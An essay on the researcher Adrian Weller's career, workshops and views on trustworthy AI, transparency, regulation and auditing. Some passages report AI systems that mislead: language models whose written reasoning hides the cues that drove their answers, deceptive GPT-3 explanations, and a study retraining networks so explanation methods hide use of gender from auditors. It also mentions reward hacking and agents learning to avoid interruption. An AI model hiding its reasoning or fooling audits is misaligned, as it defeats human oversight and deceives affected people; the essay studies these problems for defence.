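# Adrian Weller on trustworthy AI, regulation and frontier AI risk

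## His career and the research meetings he has organised

Adrian Weller researches machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. He is a Director of Research at the University of Cambridge and heads Safe and Ethical AI at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Before moving into machine learning, he worked in finance. After a mathematics degree at Trinity College, Cambridge, he traded at Goldman Sachs and Salomon Brothers, then became a managing director at Citadel in 1999 and left in 2004. Those names and dates come from AI Speakers Agency's *Adrian Weller*, which is a weak source because it is a booking agency's profile. The University of Cambridge biography mentions only senior roles in finance. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2014 for work on inference in graphical models,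 supervised by Tony Jebara. A graphical model shows which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. Inference means calculating what the whole model implies. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so Weller worked on approximations.

He joined the machine learning group at the University of Cambridge in October 2014. An early profile at the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment describes his research as mostly on graphical models and lists ethics among his other interests. By the time of a later profile, the World Economic Forum's *Adrian Weller*, he was leading work on fairness, transparency and privacy at the Turing Institute, and on trust and transparency at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies AI and its consequences. As of July 2026, his University of Cambridge homepage, *Adrian Weller*, also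 lists a Turing AI Fellowship for Trustworthy Machine Learning, the post of Programme Director for Trust and Society at the Leverhulme Centre, an MBE in 2022 and several posts advising government.

Trustworthy machine learning, the subject of that fellowship, is research on the properties that would justify relying on a learned system, such as reliability, fairness, privacy and transparency. Transparency means giving people relevant information about how a system works or why it reached a decision, and which information is relevant depends on who is asking. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. An explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model, so researchers call it faithful only if it describes what drove the output.

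Some other terms come from the more recent debate. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In a third-party audit, people independent of a developer examine its systems and practices.

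### The list of meetings

Weller has done much of his organising at two annual conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018). Researchers in this field publish much of their best work at conferences, so the programme matters more than in most sciences. A workshop is usually a one-day meeting attached to the main conference. A few researchers propose a theme, issue a call for short papers, pick the speakers and chair the panels. A symposium, a format that NIPS revived in 2015, covers a topic of wider interest. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that Weller advises, co-sponsored one of his workshops and wrote that such meetings embed safety in the wider field and give researchers a place to publish on it.

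His homepage lists 46 events he co-organised between 2015 and 2025. Eighteen are ICML and NeurIPS workshops and symposia, all from 2015 to 2022, and most of these fall into five groups.

| Theme | ICML and NeurIPS meetings |
| --- | --- |
| Social impact and law | Algorithms Among Us (2015), Machine Learning and the Law (2016) |
| Reliability | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (twice in 2016, once in 2017) |
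| Human interpretability | ICML 2017, 2018 and 2020 |
| Privacy | NeurIPS 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 |
| People working with machines | Human in the Loop Learning and Human-centric Machine Learning (2019), Human-Centered AI (2021), Human-Machine Collaboration and Teaming (2022) |
| Outside these groups | Kinds of Intelligence (2017), AI for Science (2021) |

The list is good evidence of how Weller spent his time but much weaker evidence of his opinions, because he always wrote the meeting descriptions with co-organisers, sometimes as many as six.

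### Social impact and law, 2015 to 2016

Weller organised *Algorithms Among Us*, a six-hour meeting at NIPS on 10 December 2015, with Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan. In the programme, preserved in CSER's *NIPS 2015*, they wrote that they wanted machine learning researchers to consider the consequences of their work, particularly for privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They also wanted to protect the field, because they thought a field that stays out of public debate can be harmed by it, and they gave genetic engineering as the example.

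The symposium was well timed. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of that year and that this changed quickly. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that co-sponsored the symposium, so she had an interest in saying so. One panel discussed near-term issues, and another discussed if, how and when human-level AI might arrive. Weller moderated the last panel, "What if we succeed?", on which research would be worth starting now in case it did. The eight panellists included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Shane Legg of DeepMind and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

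Krakovna (2015), who had helped to organise the day, recorded the arguments in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Ng compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, because even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead. Shanahan replied that, if so, nobody can rule out general AI in twenty years either. Ng did think that somebody else should work on long-term safety. Legg called AI safety both overblown and underemphasized, and proposed research on how to keep a system's goals stable, interrupt it and contain it.

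They also disagreed about interpretability. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which better learning methods would provide anyway without reducing performance. Percy Liang of Stanford thought researchers needed transparency to explain their systems to everyone else. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft objected that nobody had defined the word clearly enough to draw conclusions. Krakovna attributes none of these positions to Weller, but the last dispute is close to the one he took up in his workshop two years later.

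Weller, Grant and colleagues organised *Machine Learning and the Law*, a meeting at NIPS in 2016 that treated privacy, liability, transparency and fairness as legal questions. Their examples were a bank deciding on a loan, a self-driving car, and a prediction of whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. According to CSER, the law firm Clifford Chance sponsored the meeting together with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. Hardt and Barocas had already run a NIPS workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on automated decisions in employment, healthcare and policing in December 2014, before the first event on Weller's list.

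### Reliability in the wild, 2016 to 2017

The reliability workshops were more technical. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, the call for papers for the first of them, asked what grounds anyone has for expecting a system with a good record to keep it up when it meets inputs that are new or that an adversary chose. The call named three problems:

- Robustness: how a system can cope with strange or hostile inputs, and recognise the bad ones in time to act cautiously.
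- Adaptation: how it can notice that its environment has changed and respond, even when the new situations have nothing in common with its training data.
- Monitoring: how people can judge for themselves whether a large system still works, and step in when it does not.

The organisers came from an unusual mix of institutions for the time. Steinhardt, Liang, Tom Dietterich and Weller came from universities, while Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI much more capable than today's. The call used self-driving cars and surgical assistants as practical examples, but also mentioned keeping AI systems beneficial "in the long run".

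For the second edition, at NIPS in December 2016, the organisers added awareness, meaning a system's ability to tell when conditions have changed or when its own confidence is misplaced. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* also includes a question that is still relevant: which techniques would let people deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or impossible? The workshop had 29 papers. Among the invited talks, Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016) covered the goals a system learns, and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* covered inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err.

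By the third edition, at ICML in August 2017, monitoring was no longer listed among the main problems, and the opening question in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* had become when we can "trust" a system to keep performing well. Only Steinhardt and Weller were on the organising team for all three editions, which suggests that Weller was committed to the workshops and not just lending his name to a friend's proposal. This is better evidence of his interest than the word "trust", which is easy to read too much into given his later job titles.

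### Human interpretability, from 2017

Weller joined the interpretability series in its second year. The first meeting, which is not on his list, took place in New York on 23 June 2016, the same day as the first reliability workshop (*Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2016). He was one of four organisers of the 2017 meeting in Sydney. The same four edited its nine papers, published as *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017).

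In ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers wrote that doctors, judges and business executives were increasingly making serious decisions with the help of predictive models, but that the most accurate models were often black boxes, which gave these people little reassurance. Broadly, researchers could either build models that people can understand from the start or devise methods to explain a black box afterwards. The organisers invited work on both, as well as on the psychology of how people learn concepts and on ways to measure interpretability.

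The programme, printed in the workshop book (ICML, 2017), opened with an attempt at the definition that Dwork had wanted. Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues argued that a procedure is interpretable only relative to a target model, which need not be a human being. Other papers dealt with particular methods, such as a consistent way to measure how much each input contributed to the output of a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees. Weller presented "Challenges for Transparency", which was runner-up for the best paper award. He then moderated the closing panel, whose members ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists as Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Been Kim and Kush Varshney. Jebara had supervised Weller's doctorate, and Kim and Varshney were fellow organisers, so some of the participants already knew each other's work. The third reliability workshop followed the next day.

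Weller was still an organiser in 2020, when he, Xiang and colleagues described their aims in *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* in nearly the same sentences as in 2017. Organisers often reuse workshop descriptions from year to year, so the repetition is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered the aims.

### Safety, privacy and people, 2018 to 2022

In 2019 Weller co-organised a workshop on safe machine learning at a third conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the organisers set out a scheme that covered most of his earlier themes. They divided safety into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbance) and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does). Specification included fairness and reward hacking, in which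 a system scores well in a way its designers never intended. They placed interpretability and privacy under assurance, along with the problem of an agent that learns to avoid interruption because it reduces its reward.

One main goal of the workshop was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted about 100 participants and 35 accepted papers. Only five papers were about long-term safety, while fourteen were about adversarial examples, reflecting the submissions, and one was about privacy. The panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They were less sure that other near-term work would help with long-term safety, because the problems often look alike but near-term solutions may not be general enough to help with alignment.

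Of the 18 ICML and NeurIPS meetings, eight were on privacy or human-centred AI, and those eight all took place between 2018 and 2022. Weller's interests probably did change to some extent, but he was also joining subjects that were already growing, as most workshop organisers do. At ICML in 2017, while he was organising meetings on interpretability and reliability, other people were running workshops called Private and Secure Machine Learning and Human in the Loop Machine Learning.

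The meetings outside the big conferences reflect his own interests more closely. In 2018 they included Turing Institute events on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf. They also included a BBC conference on AI and the media, a United Nations track on trust in AI, and consultations with religious leaders on faith and AI at St George's House, Windsor. Few machine learning researchers of the time would have had such a varied list in one year. A 2017 workshop on algorithmic trading and two on explainable AI in finance, in 2022 and 2023, reflect his first career.

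### ICML 2024 and after

Weller's largest organising job was as one of four programme chairs for ICML 2024 in Vienna, with Zico Kolter, Katherine Heller and Nuria Oliver (ICML, *Organizers*). Programme chairs run the review and selection of papers. The conference had 9,095 attendees, compared with 2,429 in Sydney in 2017, and 7,474 reviewers. It accepted more than 2,600 main-track papers, or 27.5% of submissions (ICML, 2024).

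The four introduced a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting a technical result. Kolter, Heller and colleagues wrote in *ICML 2024* that many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers. The track produced 75 papers, a small share of the total. The chairs also set up an ethics review committee, which they presented as bringing ICML into line with NeurIPS and ICLR.

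The ICML call for papers listed trustworthy machine learning among its main topics and required every author to state the work's potential effects on society. This requirement was light, because authors whose work had only the usual implications could paste in a ready-made statement that there were many potential consequences, none of which needed highlighting. The call allowed authors to use language models as a writing aid but not to list them as authors. Weller was one of four people who ran the programme, so these choices cannot be attributed to him alone.

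Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music, first appears in the titles on his list in 2024, with a workshop on generative AI and the creative arts that he co-organised with ELSA, a European network for secure and safe AI. In 2025 ELSA and the Turing Institute held an event on how AI and journalism are shaping each other. Both subjects continue the interest in social impact he began with in 2015. None of the 46 titles contains the words "alignment", "frontier" or "language model". Those subjects appear instead in papers he co-authored. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Adrian Weller*, lists papers on the harms of increasingly agentic systems in 2023, computing power and AI governance in 2024, and frontier AI auditing in 2026.

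## What makes an AI system trustworthy, and the limits of transparency, 2017 to 2020

The fullest record of Weller's views in this period is his *Elson Ethics Lecture* (2018), which he gave to a general audience in St George's Chapel, Windsor, on 26 September. He argued that trusting something makes us vulnerable to it, so we need good grounds for thinking it deserves our trust. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who looks for competence, honesty and reliability in people, he called for measures of "justified trustworthiness". He proposed a different list for AI systems: reliable performance, fairness, privacy, appropriate influence and transparency.

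Weller said that somebody always puts an AI tool into production, and that person must be accountable if it goes wrong. In questions after the lecture, he raised the idea that learning machines might be something like children, but he warned against granting personhood to algorithms because it would let people say "my algorithm did it". His principle is easy to apply to a bank that builds its own credit model, but less clear when one company builds a system and another deploys it. Weller did not say in the lecture how the two should share the blame.

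Most of Weller's early examples were failures of reliability. In one, an image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise that no person would notice, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. In another, someone stuck black and white tape on a stop sign, and a vision system read the sign as a speed limit of 45 until the car was too close to stop. Weller blamed the habit of training a system in the lab and assuming that conditions outside will be similar, which was also the theme of his reliability workshops.

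He covered the next three properties more briefly. On fairness, he showed a soap dispenser that worked for a light-skinned hand but not for a dark-skinned one. On privacy, he wanted methods that let researchers learn from health or travel records while keeping personal data secure. He took appropriate influence to mean that companies should not use recommendations and targeted messages to steer people towards whatever they will click on, against their long-term interests. Influence is the vaguest item on the list, and he offered no way to measure it. The abstract of Weller's Cambridge talk the following May, *Trustworthy AI* (2019), lists fairness, transparency and privacy as measures of trustworthiness but omits influence.

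### Who needs to understand what

Weller had already set out his views on transparency in *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), a paper he wrote alone and extended in 2019 as the book chapter "Transparency: Motivations and Challenges". The 2017 paper lists eight things people may want from a transparent system.

| Audience | Purpose of the explanation | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | To find faults and improve the system | Society |
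| Users | To predict what the system will do in new circumstances | Society |
| The public | To become comfortable with its strengths and limits | Society |
| Users | To check one decision and challenge it | Society |
| Experts, such as regulators | To audit a decision in detail, especially after an accident | Society |
| Safety testers | To monitor the system and test it against standards | Society |
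| Users | To feel comfortable enough to keep using the system | The deployer |
| Users | To take some action, such as buying a product | The deployer |

An explanation that suits one person may be useless to another. Someone refused a bank loan needs the reason in a form they can dispute. Weller thought the need was even greater for a defendant when an algorithm had recommended six years in prison. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator may need all the data from its last few seconds, which would mean little to most passengers. Weller also warned that publishing everything could help people game the rules, expose private data and weaken the incentive to develop new systems.

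At Windsor, Weller illustrated both approaches that his interpretability workshops had covered. His example of a model that is simple from the start was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. He asked the audience to follow a small tree and perform the action at the end of the right branch, and some got the second example wrong. Even simple models quickly become hard to follow, but anyone could have checked that tree with a pencil, unlike a large neural network.

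Weller illustrated how a black box can be explained afterwards with a classifier that had learned to tell huskies from wolves but mistook one husky for a wolf. A saliency method, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, highlighted the snow in the background. Almost all the wolves in the training pictures had stood in snow, and the huskies had not. The usual test on pictures held back from the same collection would have missed this problem. He said the classifier would have called everything a wolf on an Arctic expedition.

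Such explanations are hard to evaluate. Suppose a saliency method picks out part of a photograph of a beagle. Whether that part should include the dog's legs depends on what the classifier used, so Weller thought it unhelpful to compare the explanation with what a person finds relevant. He preferred to test what people can do after hearing the explanation. They might predict the system's outputs, rebuild the system, or explain it to a newcomer who then takes the same test. If a beginner plays better chess after hearing "try to control the center", that shows the advice conveyed some understanding, without anyone having to measure the understanding directly.

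Above all, Weller wanted explanations to be faithful. He compared faithfulness to a witness's oath to tell the whole truth, and admitted that he could not define it precisely.

### Explanations that serve the deployer

Weller worried most about the last two rows of the table, because in those cases the audience for an explanation is not the one who benefits from it. For example, an online bookshop may tell a customer that it recommends a book because she bought a similar one. The real calculation is probably much more complicated, and the shop wants her to buy the book. Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the company picks it from many faithful ones to suit its own purposes.

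To show how easily this could work, he cited a 1970s psychology experiment in which people tried to jump a queue for a photocopier. By his account, 60% of those asked let the person in when given no reason, and 94% did when told "I'm in a big hurry". When the person said only that they needed to make a photocopy, which was true of everyone in the queue, 93% still agreed. He made the same point in a talk at the Hay Festival, probably in 2019. Hay Festival's *AI meets ethics* quotes him saying that "if we have an explanation, we're more likely to go with it".

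Weller's percentages are right, but they cover only the small favours, which were less than half of the experiment. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university copier and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. They counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the person asking, and as large if they had fewer. For large favours, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason and 42% when given the real one. The empty reason therefore had no effect on large favours, as the psychologists had predicted. They also excluded anyone who arrived when there was already a line at the machine, so the request did not involve pushing into a queue.

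The small-favour result is itself weak. It comes from groups of 15 or 16 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between 9 people and 14. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combined the small and large favours and got compliance rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. He thought the data were too noisy to support a confident conclusion. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, had already failed to reproduce the result in two more copier studies, although she changed some of the wording. Langer's group replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a more modest claim than Weller drew from their work.

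Later experiments with computers have given mixed results. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested a food recommendation program with 30 people and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reported that explanations did not raise people's stated trust in any condition, and lowered it for the most accurate classifier. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI's suggestion when it came with a bogus explanation than with none.

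A larger experiment provides much better evidence for Weller's worry. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate whether statements were true, read feedback from an AI system and then revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model, changed people's beliefs more than either honest explanations or false verdicts without explanations. They were less convincing when the reasoning was logically invalid, so people were paying some attention to the content. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would therefore do better to give them a plausible argument than a reason with no content.

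### The hidden road

Weller also argued that true information can do harm even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. His example was the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly's version of Braess's paradox. Six cars travel from S to T, through either U or V. The delay on each road rises with x, the number of cars using it.

| Road | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| S to U | 10x |
| U to T | x + 50 |
| S to V | x + 50 |
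| V to T | 10x |
| U to V (hidden at first) | x + 10 |

While the road from U to V is hidden, three cars take each route. Each trip takes 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83 time units, and no driver can save time by switching.

Now everyone learns about the hidden road. One driver who has been going through U tries the route S–U–V–T, which takes her 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units, so she saves two. But she has added a car to the road from V to T, and the three drivers who go through V now take 93. One of them can cut this to 92 by copying her. There are then two cars on each of the three routes, and every route takes 92 units:

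- S–U–T takes 40 + 52 = 92.
- S–V–T takes 52 + 40 = 92.
- S–U–V–T takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92.

No driver gains by switching again, so all six are 9 units worse off than when they knew less. Weller added a variation of Kelly's in which roadworks add either 0 or 30 units to the new road, with equal probability. If drivers don't know which, they avoid the new road because it is too slow on average, and everyone takes 83 units. If they know, they use it whenever it is clear, and the average journey time rises to 87.5.

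The arithmetic is correct, so more information does not always help. We cannot infer from this example how often disclosure backfires, because the result depends on the chosen delays. A toll equivalent to 15 units on the new road would also keep the drivers off it and bring everyone back to 83, even with the map public. In the lecture, Weller applied the lesson to MiFID II, the European rules that require financial firms to disclose certain information, but he gave no evidence that those rules had done harm.

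His 2017 paper gives a similar example about fairness, a simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod in which agents could see which tribe the others belonged to. Over many generations, almost all of them came to cooperate only with their own tribe. He also cites experiments in which well-meant lies increased trust. If deception can increase trust, a system's popularity is poor evidence that it deserves trust, which supports Weller's call for measures of trustworthiness.

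### Explanations in practice

In 2020 Weller co-authored two papers that tested how explanations work in practice. The first had ten authors and the second had four, and he was not the lead author on either.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which appeared at a conference in January 2020. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Engineers were the main audience for explanations, which they used mostly to debug their own models. Of the eight uses listed in the paper, five were for engineers, three were for specialists such as loan officers and content moderators, and none were for the people affected by the decisions.

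The reasons were partly technical. One insurance project aimed to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and when it finished it often picked out extremely unusual drivers who had influenced everybody's premiums. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data. Many also judged an explanation by whether it agreed with an expert's intuition, which is close to the test Weller had rejected in 2017. An explanation can pass that test without accurately describing the model.

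The sample was not random, since most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes good practice. But its members are probably more interested than most in explaining themselves, so the lack of explanations for the public is, if anything, more striking.

The second paper asked whether a dishonest developer could fool an auditor. One common check for discrimination is to see how much importance an explanation method gives to a sensitive feature such as gender or race. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took neural networks that they had already trained and trained them further with an added penalty:

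L′ = L + (α/n) Σ |∂L/∂xⱼ|

Here L is the ordinary measure of the model's error, xⱼ is the sensitive feature, and the sum runs over all n training examples. The researchers set α, the weight of the penalty, to 3. The penalty is large when a slight change in the sensitive feature would change the error, so training pushes the model to look insensitive to that feature near each example.

They tried this on four datasets, covering ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, and it fooled all six explanation methods they tested. In one dataset, the popular method SHAP had ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people. After the retraining, it did so for almost nobody. Yet the models were apparently still using the hidden features, since they were more accurate than models trained with those features held constant. This is possible because a model's output can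 barely change near the values for "male" and "female" but still differ between the two.

Retraining lowered the models' accuracy on new data by between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points, which the paper describes as little change. But it changed between 7% and 19% of individual predictions, which would matter to the people concerned. By six standard measures of fairness, some models became fairer and others less fair, with no consistent pattern. The importance scores gave almost no indication of a model's fairness, and an auditor would have learned more by directly comparing the outcomes for men and women.

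Explanations can be unfaithful even when nobody has tampered with the model. Ghassemi and colleagues (2022) audited methods that explain a black box by imitating it with a simpler model, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. The simpler models matched the black box significantly more closely for some protected groups than for others, so an explanation could be accurate for some people and poor for others.

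Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they can produce fluent explanations of their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour option A, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted hints in questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned doing so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Weller had told his Windsor audience that people, too, often invent reasons for what they have done, but that we should expect more of algorithms, a standard that these models, on this evidence, did not meet.

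### Safety against understanding

If explanations are this unreliable, it may be better to measure what we care about directly. Weller had argued since 2017 that transparency is sometimes only a means to other ends, such as safety. In the lecture he asked his audience to choose between cars that we understand but that kill 100,000 people a year and cars that we don't fully understand but that kill 1,000. The numbers were illustrative, and in the questions afterwards he used 10,000 instead of 1,000. He concluded that it may sometimes be worth putting resources directly into safety and reliability rather than interpretability. In the paper, he had suggested that society might rely on safety tests, as it does for aircraft autopilots.

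The choice is easy as he put it because he stipulated the number of deaths. In practice we have to predict next year's deaths from a system's past record, and without understanding the system we may not know when that record will stop being a good guide. He raises this problem in his own paper, asking how we can be certain that a car will perform well "in all circumstances" if we do not know how it works. The husky classifier, for example, would have passed its tests and then failed in the snow. The car that misread the taped stop sign might have had an excellent record until somebody put tape on a sign.

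The strength of this reply depends on how much conditions are likely to change. Years of ordinary driving are good evidence about more ordinary driving, and it would be hard to justify tens of thousands of deaths while waiting for a complete explanation. That driving record is much weaker evidence about a new city, a software update or a deliberate attack. Understanding how the system works helps most in those cases, provided the explanation is faithful. A saliency map designed by the developer to look reassuring would make matters worse. A good overall record is also of little use to a defendant who wants to know why an algorithm recommended six years in prison for him.

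## His advice on regulation and innovation, 2018 to 2023

After the Windsor lecture, the interviewer Martin Stanford asked who would set the standards that Weller wanted. Weller replied that society as a whole had to decide what it wanted. The Turing Institute would not set the standards, but its researchers could find out what was technically feasible. He called the UK government "admirably thoughtful" and pointed to the select committees and expert reports of the previous few years. He said these had produced a general consensus that the country needed a stewardship body to consider such questions over the long term. He thought "reflex regulatory responses" would be the wrong idea.

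Stanford suggested that the pursuit of profit would get in the way. Weller expected people to demand responsible innovation, and thought researchers could help by establishing what was possible, so that society knew where best to set ethical limits. Research could plausibly help in this way with some of the properties he cared about. For example, if hospitals can pool their records without exposing any patient, a strict privacy rule does much less harm to medical research. He also expected help from the bodies that write technical standards, and from the Partnership on AI, through which he said the big companies were "trying to be helpful". His view of the companies was generous, since they had an obvious interest in standards that suited them.

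Weller came closest to proposing new restrictions when he discussed influence. He thought the scale and personalisation of marketing were new, and that nudging many people slightly could affect an election. He was wary of interfering with free speech, but pointed out that society already outlaws hate speech and the marketing of alcohol to minors. Neither comparison is very close, because hate speech laws forbid certain content and the alcohol rules protect a certain audience, whereas a targeted political message may be lawful and go to an adult. A rule against the combined effect of millions of such messages would have to apply to the targeting system itself, and he did not propose one.

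He also wanted to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A person's mistake affects one case, but a badly programmed system can repeat it thousands or millions of times. This is hard to reconcile with patience over regulation, because a system can keep repeating its mistake while a committee studies the problem.

His views were close to official thinking. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that further study should come before regulation. The Royal Society opposed overarching rules for machine learning in 2017 but accepted that some uses might need restricting. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient and recommended a voluntary code, under which companies would tell users when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions.

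### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

When Weller spoke, the government had just created its stewardship body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to help ensure responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors. He later served on its advisory board. The Centre could research, consult and recommend, but not make rules or punish anyone. Ministers had planned to establish it in statute but never did.

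The Centre sometimes recommended measures it had no power to impose. In February 2020 it recommended that an independent regulator oversee the systems that online platforms use to target people, and that researchers get secure access to the platforms' data. It also called for public archives of political advertisements and of advertisements for age-restricted products. Later that year, in a review of bias, it recommended that public bodies be required to disclose their use of algorithms in significant decisions about individuals. These recommendations went further than anything Weller had proposed at Windsor, but they were the Centre's and do not show what he argued for on the board.

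In 2021 the Centre published a plan for a private market in AI assurance, in which independent firms would check AI systems much as accountants check company books. The Centre was meant to take a long-term view, but it kept its name and purpose for little more than five years. The government disbanded the advisory board in 2023 and renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

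Weller's homepage lists workshops on data protection, AI and fairness that he co-organised in 2021 and 2022 with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. It also lists his membership of UNESCO's expert group on the ethics of AI. The group drafted a non-binding recommendation, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Under the recommendation, responsibility must always lie with people or organisations, and AI systems should not have legal personality. This matches Weller's objection at Windsor to personhood for algorithms, but many experts and then government negotiators worked on the text, so the match is not evidence that he was responsible for that provision.

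### Explanations and policy trade-offs

Asking for an explanation of an automated decision can reveal disagreements that have little to do with the technology. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argued that having to state objectives explicitly may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left obscure. Someone usually has to choose a quantity for a learning system to maximize or minimize.

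Bail is a good example, which the economist Diane Coyle discussed in her own article, *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy* (2020). Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, and a model correctly estimates how likely each is to commit an offence if released.

| Estimated risk | Defendants | Would offend | Would not offend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
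| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

If the court detains only the 60% group, it stops 120 people from offending and locks up 80 who would have done nothing wrong. If it detains the 30% group as well, it stops another 90 and locks up another 210 needlessly. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many needless detentions we would accept to stop one person from offending. Call that number w. The court should then detain a defendant whose probability of offending is p whenever

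wp > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + w).

A threshold of 30% implies that w is about 2.3, and a threshold of 60% implies that it is about 0.7. We cannot determine from any amount of data which is right. A judge who decides case by case also relies on such a number but never has to state it, and another judge may use a very different one.

A defendant may learn from a technical explanation exactly which facts raised his score and still not know why the court set the threshold at 30%, or who chose it. Coyle and Weller concluded that some of the hardest challenges concern the accountability of organisations that use machine learning, not the technology itself. According to Coyle, one in three local authorities in Britain were reportedly already using algorithms or machine learning for decisions on matters such as welfare claims.

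Making objectives explicit can also make agreement harder. People who disagree about the purpose of bail can all accept a rule that leaves the decision to a judge, but they might never agree on a value for w. Coyle herself doubted that we can reduce law and regulation to clearly stated goals for an algorithm, so she wanted the agencies using these systems to be open about how they govern them. But once a court uses the model, somebody has to set the threshold, and if legislators don't, the choice may fall to the company that supplies the software.

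### From principles to evidence

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that such principles are not binding, that their requirements are often unclear, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows them. They compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety.

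They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence. A company that promises to respect privacy commits itself to very little, but if it claims that raw data never leaves a user's phone, an expert with the right access can check.

The 2020 report has 59 authors, listed roughly in order of contribution, and Weller is 46th. Except for the five lead authors, being listed does not imply agreement with everything in it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, summarised and updated the report for *Science*. Weller was one of five people who contributed equally after the lead author, so this paper is much better evidence of his views. Its main proposals for outside scrutiny were these:

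| Mechanism | How it works | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red teams | Specialists attack a system to find weaknesses before an enemy does | Most work inside large companies and government labs, and seldom share experience |
| Audit trails | Developers record the origin of their data, their risk assessments and what the system does | Most applications have no agreed standard for these records |
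| Third-party audits | Outsiders examine confidential material and report whether the developer's claims are true | Auditors need reasons to be honest, and failure needs consequences |
| Bounties | Developers pay outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws | Researchers have limited access and often poor relations with developers |
| Incident sharing | Developers report failures so that others can learn from them | A company that reports its failures may look worse than one that hides them |

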